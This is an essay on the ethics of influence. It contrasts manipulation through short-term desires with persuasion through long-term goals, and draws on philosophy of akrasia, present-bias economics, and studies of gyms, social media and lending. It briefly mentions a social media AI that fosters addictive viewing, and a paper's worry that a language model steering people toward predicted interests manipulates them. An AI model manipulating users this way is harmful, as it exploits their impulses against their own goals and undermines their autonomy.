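# Short-term desires, long-term goals and the ethics of influence

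## What does the theory say?

Manipulation and persuasion are both ways of getting another person to do something, and moral philosophers have long tried to say how they differ. One answer is that manipulation works on a person's short-term desires and persuasion works on their long-term goals. Suppose a colleague urges a drink on a recovering alcoholic at an office party, and a financial adviser shows a client how paying more into her pension now would let her stop work at sixty, as she has long hoped to. On this view, the colleague manipulates by appealing to a craving the alcoholic feels at that moment, and the adviser persuades by appealing to an aim the client has held for years. A companion idea is that the colleague acts badly because the drink would damage the alcoholic's life in the long run, and the adviser acts well because the pension would improve the client's.

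### The basic terms

Influence here means any attempt to change what another person does, either directly or by changing what they believe, want or feel. The person making the attempt is the influencer, and the person whose behavior they are trying to change is the target. This category is very broad, and Cohen (2025) remarks in *An Elusive Concept* that it could be stretched to cover all human communication. Manipulation is one kind of influence, but it is hard to say what distinguishes it from the rest.

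Philosophers usually approach that question by contrasting manipulation with coercion and with rational persuasion. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein understands coercion as the use or threat of force. A thief who demands "your money or your life" coerces, and Sunstein is willing to say the same of an employer who threatens to fire anyone who won't work on Saturdays. People under coercion still have alternatives (they can pay a fine or go to jail), but they usually know exactly what someone is doing to them.

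Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds two conditions: the influencer is open about their goals, and the target changes their mind only if they still find the evidence convincing after examining it themselves.

Manipulation is a form of influence that uses neither force nor good arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. In each, a man called Irving has failed to convince a woman called Tonya by giving her reasons, so he tries something else, such as charming her, nagging her, making her feel guilty, exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, or convincing her that her friends will reject her.

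Defining manipulation as influence that is "neither coercion nor rational persuasion" is too broad, because much innocent conduct fits that description. Cohen gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. People do these things to make an impression, largely without argument, but hardly anyone would normally call them manipulators for it. The theory therefore adds a claim about which desires the influencer uses.

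### Two questions, two claims

A theory of manipulation should answer two questions, which both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Cohen treat separately. The identification question is which acts of influence are manipulation. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why.

Sunstein prefers to define manipulation before judging it, because a manipulative act might turn out to be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also wants a neutral sense of the word. He thinks it should pick out facts about an act, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. One could instead treat "manipulative" like "generous" or "cruel", words that already praise or condemn the acts they describe.

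Even so, how we define manipulation limits what we can sensibly say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation were every form of influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and were always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview would be wrong.

The theory has a separate claim for each question.

- The route claim answers the identification question. Influence is manipulation when it works through a short-term desire, and persuasion when it works through a long-term goal.
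- The interests claim answers the evaluation question. Influence is ethical when what it promotes supports the target's long-term interests, and unethical when it undermines them.

A short-term desire is a strong desire, felt at the moment of choice, for something available now or soon. If the person acts on it with little reflection, it is an impulse. A long-term goal is an aim that a person holds over time and would state when nothing was tempting them. Long-term interests are whatever makes the person's life go well over time, whether or not the person aims at it. A runner with a damaged knee may have the long-term goal of finishing a marathon, even though it is in their long-term interest never to run one. The route claim concerns what the target wants, while the interests claim concerns what is good for them.

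In the route claim, "persuasion" covers more than rational persuasion, since an influencer can appeal to a long-term goal with poor evidence or none. The claim also makes sense only if coercion is excluded. A mugging isn't persuasion, even though the mugger exploits the victim's long-term goal of staying alive.

The interests claim, for its part, contains nothing about method. It judges influence entirely by what the influencer is promoting.

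Even together, the two claims don't entail that manipulation is wrong. That conclusion needs a further premise, that influence through a short-term desire always promotes something against the target's long-term interests. Showing that persuasion is always ethical requires the matching premise about long-term goals. Many familiar cases fit both premises, but others don't.

### Four cases

The example of the drink at the office party comes from *Temptation and the Manipulation of Desire* (Hughes, 1999). Frank is a recovering alcoholic in a rehabilitation programme. He has gone five months without a drink and is gaining confidence, but he knows he is vulnerable and generally stays away from alcohol. At a party for a close friend who is retiring, a co-worker who knows about his condition encourages him to have just one drink in the friend's honour. Frank thinks this is reasonable and is tempted.

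Hughes takes the co-worker to be deliberately exploiting Frank's desire for alcohol when his resistance is likely to be low, although the co-worker also appeals to friendship. Hughes doesn't say whether Frank drinks, but the interests claim doesn't depend on it, because the co-worker is promoting something that endangers Frank's recovery even if he refuses.

Suppose someone has wanted for months to get fit, but when the evening comes she would rather stay on the sofa. A friend promises her a milkshake afterwards if she comes to the gym, and she goes because she wants the milkshake.

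A fraudster meets a man who is saving for retirement, asks him about the house by the sea where he hopes to live, and sells him a worthless investment as the way to afford it. The man thinks about it for two weeks and buys it because he cares about his old age, not because of an impulse.

Finally, an adviser explains to a client what her pension is likely to pay and what a larger contribution would add. The advice is sound, and the client takes it because she wants to stop work at sixty.

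| | Supports the target's long-term interests | Undermines the target's long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Works through a short-term desire | The friend with the milkshake: manipulation, ethical | Frank's colleague: manipulation, unethical |
| Works through a long-term goal | The pension adviser: persuasion, ethical | The fraudster: persuasion, unethical |

The two claims are about different questions, so strictly speaking they can't contradict each other. But people who call an act manipulation usually mean it as a criticism, and in that looser sense the claims can agree or disagree. They agree about Frank's colleague, who is a manipulator and acts wrongly, and about the adviser, who is a persuader and acts acceptably. They disagree about the friend, who is a manipulator under the route claim but acts acceptably under the interests claim, and about the fraudster, who is a persuader under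 the first but acts wrongly under the second.

Someone who holds both claims can accept these results and say that some manipulation is ethical and some persuasion is unethical. This is easier to accept for the milkshake than for the fraud. Most people would say that the fraudster manipulated his victim, or at least deceived him, and "persuaded" seems a weak word for what happened. One could put the fraud in a separate category of deception, which Sunstein describes as intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. The route claim would then apply only to honest influence, and would not cover many of the cases that make people want a theory of manipulation.

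The gym case is somewhat troubling too. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion by language models, considers training such models to distinguish people's immediate preferences from their long-run best interests. But it raises the concern that a model that encouraged people to do what they don't want to do, because it predicted that they would be better off, might be practising a "more insidious type of manipulation". The friend with the milkshake has one advantage over such a model, because the woman on the sofa had the goal of getting fit before the friend spoke.

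### Why people find it attractive

Many of the cases people think of as manipulation resemble Frank's. Sunstein opens with a list of examples for the reader to sort. In one, a company promotes a high-cost credit card by stressing its very low introductory rate and showing happy people with their new purchases. In another, a social media platform's AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, and some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted. In both, the target gets something attractive now and the harm comes later. Advertising has drawn the same complaint for decades. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man beset by demons who fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Anyone who takes their idea of manipulation from examples like these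 will find it hard to see that the route claim and the interests claim are separate.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, suggests a possible deeper psychological reason in the forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. People tend to regard a motivation as part of their own free will if they are happy with it, and as an urge that undermines their will if they are not. If that is right, an influencer who stirs up an unwelcome craving will seem to be acting through the target, while one who appeals to a goal the target is proud of will seem only to be helping.

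Byrnes considers the intuition incoherent and doesn't offer this as a defence of it. He adds that people are more likely to call an exchange "counsel" if it seems good to them and "manipulation" if it seems bad. The post gives no experimental evidence for this conjecture, but it should make us a little suspicious of the route claim. People may first decide that they dislike an influence, and only then describe the desire it worked on as a mere impulse.

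The theory also handles emotion better than some of its rivals. If manipulation were just non-rational influence, graphic pictures of smoking's harms would be manipulative whenever they told the smoker nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such pictures as a case where that verdict looks wrong. A defender of the route claim can say that the pictures work through the smoker's goal of staying healthy, and so they persuade. One might answer that they work through an immediate fear that the smoker wants to be rid of. It isn't obvious how to tell which route the pictures take.

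### Where the parts come from

No philosopher seems to have defended the route claim and the interests claim as a single theory, but each claim resembles other views, some of them very old. Cohen traces the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion to Plato's distinction between rhetoric and dialectic, the method of question and answer. Plato complains that rhetoric aims at what is pleasant and neglects what is best, which comes close to both claims.

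Among modern philosophers, Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, come nearest to the route claim. They take from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas the idea that people pursue things because they think them good in themselves, useful or pleasant. People can be influenced through each kind of end. Giving reasons why something is good is persuasion, and changing the incentives for it is bargaining. Fischer and Illies propose to call it manipulation when an influencer makes something more attractive emotionally, provided that the target remains free to choose otherwise. On this account, a parent who adds sugar to the porridge so that the children eat it happily is manipulating them, and so is a canteen that lays out healthy food to look tempting.

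These closely resemble the milkshake, and Fischer and Illies don't object to them. They think manipulation is morally neutral in itself and can serve good or bad ends. They also draw the line in a slightly different place from the route claim, because pleasant and short-term are not the same thing. Someone may save for ten years for the pleasure of a long voyage, and a good reason may concern the next five minutes. Other writers have approached the same subject through temptation or, like Robert Noggle in his mistake account, through the idea that manipulators try to get people to make mistakes.

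The other half of the route claim, about persuasion, has a precedent in an online essay, *manipulation as withholding* (2016). Its author imagines bleeding badly while a companion is absorbed in a video game, and telling the companion to stop playing and call an ambulance or else feel guilty later for having gone against a deeper desire. *manipulation as withholding* argues that if the companion really does care whether the author lives, reminding them of that is "hardly manipulative". The example is persuasive, although the desire is deep rather than long-term, and the appeal to guilt would look different if the companion did not care.

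*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, comes closest to stating the interests claim. It proposes that influence may be acceptable if it helps users pursue their own goals, if it is open, and if users who understand what is going on can still refuse. The interests claim is less strict, since it keeps only something like the first condition. In forum debates about influence, some people prefer a related test based on whether the target will later regret what they did.

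Some linguists define manipulation partly by its effect on the target. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) follows earlier work on the evolution of language in calling communication persuasion when it benefits the speaker and is neutral or beneficial for the hearer, and manipulation when it benefits only the speaker and leaves the hearer worse off. This definition uses the interests claim to answer the identification question, and it reverses the route claim's verdicts on exactly the two disputed cases. The fraudster becomes a manipulator, and the friend with the milkshake becomes a persuader, assuming that she enjoys the company. The philosopher Anne Barnhill holds a weaker version of this view. In her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, manipulation typically, but not necessarily, produces a response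 that is against the target's self-interest.

As an answer to the evaluation question, however, the interests claim has little support among philosophers. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports "few, if any" defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target. The entry points to the long argument over nudges. These are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards better decisions, such as putting fruit at eye level. Critics who think some nudges wrongly manipulate people object to them even though they know the nudges do those people good.

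## How can someone's short-term desires be turned against their long-term goals?

Frank wants to stay sober, and at the party he also wants a drink. The route claim assumes that people have conflicts like this and that an influencer can affect which desire they act on. Philosophers have discussed such conflicts since Socrates, and economists now have a simple mathematical model of them. Most of this work is about a person facing temptation alone, but it is easy to see where someone else could intervene.

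### Akrasia

Akrasia, which many philosophers also call weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The Greek word means a lack of power, which the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* explains as a lack of power over oneself in the face of temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives a more exact definition from the philosopher Donald Davidson. An akratic person acts intentionally, believes they could do something else, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered.

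Some philosophers, including Socrates and, in the twentieth century, R. M. Hare, have denied that people ever freely act against their own judgement. Hare thought that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. He concluded that when someone seems to act against their judgement, either they can't help it or they are only repeating what other people think they ought to do. If he were right, a tempter could succeed only by overpowering the target or changing the target's mind.

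J. L. Austin replied with a story about dinner at a college high table. The dessert is an ice-cream bombe with one segment for each diner, and Austin, who is very fond of ice cream, takes two. He gives in calmly, without snatching or losing control of himself, and perhaps against his principles. Most people will recognise something like this in themselves, and Davidson thought it absolutely certain that such actions exist. Alfred Mele has suggested that they happen partly because a reward that seems close can motivate people more strongly than their considered view of its value would.

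### Changing the target's mind

Temptation often works by changing what the person thinks is best. Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, starts from resolutions, which he understands as intentions that people form to resist desires they expect to have later. For Holton, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, even if the person no longer thinks the resolution was right. When someone under temptation reconsiders a resolution, desire may overwhelm their judgement, which is akrasia. Or it may corrupt their judgement, so that they do what seems best to them then, though it wouldn't have seemed best in a cooler moment. Holton adds that desire may also move people to act before they have made any judgement.

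Holton argued in his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, that people who give in to ordinary temptation typically change their judgement, while addicts often give in without changing their minds, according to a discussion of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Frank is an alcoholic, but his case looks more like ordinary temptation, since he comes to think that one drink in his friend's honour is reasonable.

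Holton gives the example of a man called Homer, who resolves to go running every day. When the alarm goes off on the first morning, Homer is comfortable in bed and starts to wonder whether he really wants to be an early-morning runner. Holton says Homer can remind himself of the resolution but shouldn't suspend it to see whether it still looks sensible. He compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts off a sluice to feel the force of the water.

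This suggests that an influencer could try to get the target to reconsider. It may be enough to ask "are you sure you still want to do this?" at seven in the morning. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that Holton's defence would hold even if nobody prompted the target, because the intention not to reconsider is as open to temptation as the original resolution. It also isn't sensible to refuse to reconsider in all circumstances. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, points out that Homer ought to stay at home if he has injured his ankle or been up all night with sick children. A tempter can therefore offer the kind of excuse that is sometimes a good one.

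Schwenkler also describes a form of temptation in which the person never goes back on the decision. In his example, a writer decides to finish a section of a paper by noon. He gets coffee, reads a chapter of a relevant book, reformats his bibliography and answers a few emails, and by noon he has written only a paragraph and a footnote. He never decided to stop writing, and each thing he did seemed compatible with his decision, because deciding to finish by noon doesn't settle how to spend the morning. Schwenkler calls this "temptation to violation", and he calls the more familiar kind, where the person revises the decision, "temptation to indecision".

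In temptation to violation, the person hasn't changed their judgement of what is best, but they misjudge what counts as keeping to it. This isn't akrasia in the usual sense, because they don't believe they are doing anything they shouldn't. Schwenkler imagines a devil who specialises in the words "only" and "just", as in "it's only a short break".

Frank's co-worker says something similar when he suggests just one drink. If Frank has decided never to touch alcohol, he can't accept without revising that decision, but if he decided more vaguely to stay out of trouble, he may tell himself that a toast doesn't count.

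In both of Schwenkler's forms of temptation, the tempter may argue a good deal. An influencer can work through a short-term desire by putting a bottle in front of someone, but he can also supply the excuse that person needs to give in. To an observer, supplying the excuse may look very much like giving reasons.

### Present bias

Economists explain many of the same reversals without mentioning judgement or resolutions. They suppose that people have present bias, which means that they give extra weight to what happens now over everything later. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe this as the most common model of choice over time in behavioral economics. In its simplest form, which Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, uses for day-to-day decisions, the formula is:

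value now = u(now) + β × (sum of all later u)

Here u, for utility, measures how good or bad each day is for the person, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the person cares about all days equally. If β is 0.5, every day after today counts half as much as today. There is no other discounting, so a day next year counts as much as tomorrow.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate the effect with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They think virtually everyone choosing in February would pick the seven hours, but most people would put the work off if they could choose again on April 1. With β at 0.5, both options count for half in February, so a person compares −3.5 with −4 and prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight still count for half, so the person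 compares −7 with −4 and prefers to wait.

Ordinary impatience can't explain why people reverse a plan when its date arrives. In the older economic model, people discount the future by the same proportion for each day of delay, so the date's arrival alone never changes their minds. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias* that this model also gives absurd results over long periods. If someone cared 1 percent less about each day than about the day before it, a day one year away would matter only about 2.6 percent as much as today (0.99^365). People aren't that indifferent to next year, although many discount tomorrow by at least 1 percent.

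### Three worked examples

In these examples β is 0.5, the value O'Donoghue and Rabin use in theirs. The units are arbitrary.

A man gives future pleasure and displeasure half the weight he gives them in the present. A late night out would bring him 6 units of pleasure, then 10 units of displeasure the next day, when he has to work. If a friend invites him a day ahead, both are in the future, so he values the plan at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and declines. If the friend waits and asks on the night itself, the pleasure counts in full and the displeasure for half, so he values the plan at 6 − 5 = +1 and goes. The friend changes his decision by choosing when to ask, without offering him anything extra or telling him anything false.

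Another man enjoys such evenings less. He would get 4 units of pleasure and the same 10 units of later harm, which present bias halves to 5. Even on the night, he values the outing at 4 − 5 = −1 and says no. Then the friend adds an immediate pull worth 2, perhaps by buying him a drink or making it awkward to leave. The total rises to +1, and he stays. Without present bias, he would have valued the evening at 4 − 10 = −6, and the friend would have needed a pull of more than 6 instead of more than 1.

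For the third person, the woman on the sofa, going to the gym takes 6 units of effort at the time and brings 10 units of benefit later. A day ahead, she halves both because both are in the future, so she values going at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 and plans to go. When the evening comes, the effort is immediate and she halves only the benefit, so the value falls to −6 + 5 = −1 and she stays on the sofa. The friend's milkshake adds an immediate incentive of 2, which raises the value to +1, and she goes.

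| | A day ahead | At the moment | At the moment, with a pull of 2 | With all days counted equally, before any pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night out, pleasure 6, cost 10 | −2 | +1 | (not needed) | −4 |
| Night out, pleasure 4, cost 10 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −6 |
| Gym, effort 6, benefit 10 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +4 |

The same push of 2 harms the second man and helps the woman at the gym. This remains true if we count the pull itself as a real pleasure, which makes his total −4 and hers +6. At the moment of choice, both go from −1 before the push to +1 after it, so nobody could tell the harmful push from the helpful one by looking only at how it moved the target. The cases differ in what happens afterwards. Economists usually treat the last column as the better guide to a person's welfare, but whether the far-sighted view deserves that authority is a philosophical question.

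The arithmetic also shows why a well-meaning influencer might use a short-term desire. If the friend had talked about fitness instead, he would have had to convince her that the gym was worth more than 12 to her, rather than 10, to get her off the sofa. Because later benefits count for half, he needs 2 units of future benefit to match 1 unit of milkshake. The lower β is, the more future benefit it takes to persuade someone at the last minute by appealing to their long-term goals.

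### Seeing it coming

People differ in how well they predict their own reversals. A naive person assumes that what they want for tomorrow will still be what they want when tomorrow comes, while a sophisticated person knows that it won't be. In the first example, a naive man would agree to meet his friends at the bar for company, sure that he would leave early, whereas a sophisticated man would stay at home.

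Most people are probably somewhere in between. Laibson describes a partly naive person as someone who knows they have present bias but underestimates it. Suppose the man's true β is 0.5 and he thinks it is 0.8. He predicts that on the night he will value going out at 6 − 8 = −2, so he sees no danger in turning up at the bar. If the pleasure were 9, he would predict 9 − 8 = +1 and keep away. He therefore avoids strong temptations but exposes himself to moderate ones that he wrongly expects to resist.

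Laibson argued in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that sophisticated people have a motive to restrict their own future choices. Frank restricts his by staying away from alcohol, but the co-worker reaches him at one of the few parties he could hardly miss. Laibson's later survey, however, found surprisingly few products that people buy purely to restrict themselves. His examples include software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Volunteers in experiments will often accept a restriction when it is free, but few will pay for one. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that models with at least some naivety seem to fit behavior better, since people repeatedly predict that they will start the diet tomorrow.

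Foreseeing your own impatience can sometimes lead you to a worse choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with one free cinema ticket and no money for another. The films over the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, and her β is 0.5, so she counts any later film at half its value. If she is naive, she skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the last, which counts as 6.5. On the third Saturday, she gives in and sees the film worth 8. If she is sophisticated, she does worse. She knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and go then. She foresees that too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 5 and uses her ticket on the worst film of the four.

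The result is different if she has to miss one of the films to write a report. A naive person puts the report off every week until she has to miss the best film. A sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, because she foresees that if she delayed again, she would end up missing the best film.

An influencer can therefore use different lines on different people. "You can start tomorrow" works on naive people. "You know you'll give in eventually, so why not now?" doesn't work on someone who is confident of holding out, but it can work on a sophisticated person, and it is more effective because it may be true.

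### The planner and the doer

An older economic model comes closer to the everyday idea of a divided self. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, treat a person as an organisation containing a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. They compare the conflict between the two to that between a firm's owners and managers, and think people and firms use the same techniques to deal with it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model when awarding Thaler the economics prize and noted that people with self-control problems may fail to carry out the best plan even when they can work it out.

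Thaler and Shefrin offer their two selves, the planner and the doer, as a model of how people choose. The model fits the route claim almost perfectly, since one could say that persuaders talk to the planner and manipulators go straight to the doer. But its usefulness to economists is not evidence that an influencer can address one self without the other. The present-bias model has no such division. In that model, the person on the sofa weighs the milkshake and her future fitness together, but gives the milkshake extra weight because it is immediate. She can still respond to her long-term goal at the moment of choice if the benefit is large enough.

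A preference for the present may not be a weakness. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" implies that the person is making a mistake. Someone may take a small reward today because they doubt that the larger one will arrive, and they may be right. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to develop the theory of present bias, warn against using it to explain too much. They think differences in how much people smoke, for instance, are far more likely to come from taste, price and peer pressure than from differences in present bias.

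### What an influencer can do

Timing is the method that takes the least effort, as the first night out showed, and it can favor either short-term desires or long-term goals. Ericson and Laibson mention a researcher who agrees to review a paper while the deadline is far away, and then puts the work off whenever she can. People who want help with something tedious therefore have a better chance if they ask early. The friend with the milkshake could also have asked early, by getting the woman to book a class with him the day before, when she still valued the gym at +2.

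A tempter can also push the costs into the future. If the man in the first example bore the whole cost of 10 that evening, he would value the evening at 6 − 10 = −4 and go home. When the cost comes the next morning, he values the evening at +1. Teachers do the reverse when they set quizzes and deadlines, which give students an immediate reason to do work whose real benefits come years later. Laibson notes that most of his students don't welcome this.

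The same explanation applies less clearly to "buy now, pay later" offers, including the credit card with the low introductory rate in Sunstein's list. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that present bias is about when people enjoy or suffer things, not when money changes hands. A man with savings who buys a television will have less to spend on other things later, whether he pays today or in six months. Delaying the bill should matter more to someone who has no savings and couldn't otherwise have the television now.

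Tempters can also make a desire harder to resist by making its object vivid. Holton describes the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come back. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting than those who could not. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Seeing the two cookies made waiting as hard as seeing the one did, though Mischel had expected that reminding the children of the reward for waiting would help them. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider, but it may simply have made them hungrier.

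Holton also cites research by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, who found that concentrating on the benefits of holding out tended to make people more likely to give in, because those benefits seemed less valuable under temptation. This effect occurred only when the two rewards were of roughly similar value. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it strengthened people's resolve. So a friend who reminds Frank at the party how good sobriety is may help him if he sees a great deal at stake, but similar encouragement could easily backfire with someone wavering over a second biscuit.

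Many people would add fatigue to the list. Holton's account of willpower depends partly on the idea that it tires with use in the short run, like a muscle. Psychologists call this tiring ego depletion. In the best-known experiment, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, hungry students sat near freshly baked chocolate cookies, and some had to eat radishes instead of the cookies. Those students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle in less than half the time the others took. If the muscle theory is right, an influencer could wear someone down with one demand and then make another.

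Large replication studies have found little or no effect. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues found an average effect close to zero across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. Another multi-laboratory study that year did find an effect, but only of about a tenth of a standard deviation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model has increasingly come under question, and newer theories treat self-control as a skill that need not take effort.

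We can't infer much from these projects about a nurse at the end of a night shift, because they used short laboratory tasks. She may well be easier to influence, if only because she is paying less attention and wants the conversation to end. But there is little reason now to think that each refusal leaves her with less willpower for the next.

Repeated asking can work even if refusing once doesn't make it harder to refuse again. Schwenkler discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a pianist has dinner every night before his performance with a friend who loves wine. Each morning the pianist clearly prefers to play well and refuse the wine. Each evening the friend offers him some, and he is inclined to accept. Suppose he refuses nine times out of ten, and each evening is independent of the others. The chance that he refuses ten times in a row is 0.9 to the power of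 10, or about 35 percent, so he will probably drink at least once in ten evenings. In reality the evenings won't be independent, because refusing may become a habit, or giving in once may make it easier to give in again.

A single lapse spoils only one performance for the pianist, but Holton's smoker has a harder problem because no single cigarette does much harm. She would rather give up soon than not at all, but whenever someone offers her a cigarette, she would rather smoke it than resist. Each time, she can satisfy both preferences by smoking that cigarette and then giving up, but the same is true of the next one, so she never gives up. If a tempter tells her that one more won't make any difference, the claim is very nearly true.

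## What is the evidence that people are influenced in this way?

Firms can make a lot of money from customers who give in to short-term desires or underestimate how often they will. Economists have measured this in gyms, credit markets and social media, and researchers have also run experiments on website design and chatbots. The studies provide good evidence that people act against their own plans, and in some cases that a firm gains when they do, but much less evidence about what firms intend.

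### Plans that people don't keep

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, customers could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits. At $80 a month, membership was cheaper than the pass only for someone who went more than eight times a month. The 866 members who paid at least $70 a month went 4.36 times a month on average in their first six months, or $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money with passes. Among those who joined early in the study period, the average monthly member paid about $1,400 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

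Gym members may have expected to go more often than they did. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 gym-goers in a Californian shopping mall, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the following month. Members in the New England records averaged 4.17 visits a month. This is suggestive, but these were different people on the other side of the country, and nobody checked how often the 48 actually went.

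A more charitable explanation is that some people like flat fees. When the interviewers asked the same 48 people to suppose they would go five times a month, 18 still preferred a $70 monthly contract to passes that would cost $50 in total. A person who knows she is lazy may also want each visit to be free, so she has one less excuse to stay at home. Or members may value being able to leave at any time, since the clubs' annual contract was cheaper per month but committed them for a year.

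The way people cancelled is hard to reconcile with any of this. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, although they had paid extra for the freedom to leave. On average, monthly members let more than two full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. This cost them $187, even though they could cancel with a note or by speaking to someone at the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that people who understood their own present bias would delay cancelling for days rather than months. They think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident, either about their self-control or about how efficiently they would deal with chores.

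"Paying Not to Go to the Gym" acknowledges that sales pressure could also explain most of its findings, though not people's optimistic forecasts of how often they would go. One health insurer told its members in writing that they could either get a discount on gym membership or pay $6 a visit. Those who chose the monthly contract still paid an average of $10.31 a visit, so ignorance of the alternative can't fully explain their choice.

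With social media, the problem is doing too much rather than too little. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied how much of their use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group couldn't immediately override them. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with the control group.

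Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks with the limits, which is striking because people rarely pay to restrict themselves in other settings.

The researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that using social media today makes people want more of it tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day in the long run, or 31 percent of the total, which is more than the 22 minutes that limits removed.

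The 31 percent figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment and depends on assumptions about how habits fade. Wanting a restriction also may not be good evidence of a self-control problem. In a gym experiment by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, about half the people who accepted a contract committing them to go more often also accepted one committing them to go less often, which suggests that some were confused or trying to please the experimenters. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept choosing limits for 12 weeks, and that those who did tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down.

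In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song emphasise how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent didn't want to change their phone use at all. A person can also spend longer on Instagram than she meant to and still be better off for having it. Overuse costs American users an estimated $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

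The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across the platforms, and it included no one under 18. It didn't vary anything the platforms do, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from their design and how much from people's ordinary interest in gossip and entertainment.

### Contracts that profit from broken plans

Gyms are an awkward case for the route claim. People join because they want to be fit, and a salesman who talks about how they'll feel by the summer is appealing to that long-term goal. Under the route claim, he is persuading them. The club profits later when members stay home, but it has done nothing to make staying home more attractive. So evidence that a firm profits from short-term desires isn't by itself evidence that it manipulates anyone in the route claim's sense.

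DellaVigna and Malmendier also worked out the most profitable contract to offer customers who overestimate their self-control. It would charge less than cost for each visit, renew automatically and take some trouble to cancel. Of the 97 clubs they surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed until the member cancelled. Members on annual contracts, which expired on their own, paid no more on average than they would have for passes.

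Credit can work in a similar way. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lending to people with present bias. Lenders in the model offer cheap terms to anyone who repays quickly and charge large penalties to anyone who falls behind. In a simplified example, a borrower can repay 100 next month, or pay nothing then and 182 the month after. Her β, the weight she gives to anything later than the present, is 0.5, but she believes it is 0.55. She therefore expects to repay the 100 next month, because she thinks the later payment will then feel like 100.1. When the month comes, it feels like only 91, so she delays and owes 182.

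When she signs, both payments are in the future, so she prefers paying 100 on time to paying 182 later. She expects that next month the later payment will feel like 0.55 × 182 = 100.1, just enough to make her pay on time. When the month comes, it feels like 0.5 × 182 = 91, so she delays and pays 182. She overestimated her β by only 0.05, but the lender had set the penalty so that this small error was enough to make her delay. A borrower who knew that her β was 0.5 would have predicted this and looked for a different loan.

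In the model, competition between lenders doesn't solve the problem. Lenders make no excess profit, because they compete by improving the terms borrowers expect to use. They recover what this costs them through penalties borrowers don't expect to pay. Borrowers also take out larger loans than they should, because they underestimate the cost of borrowing.

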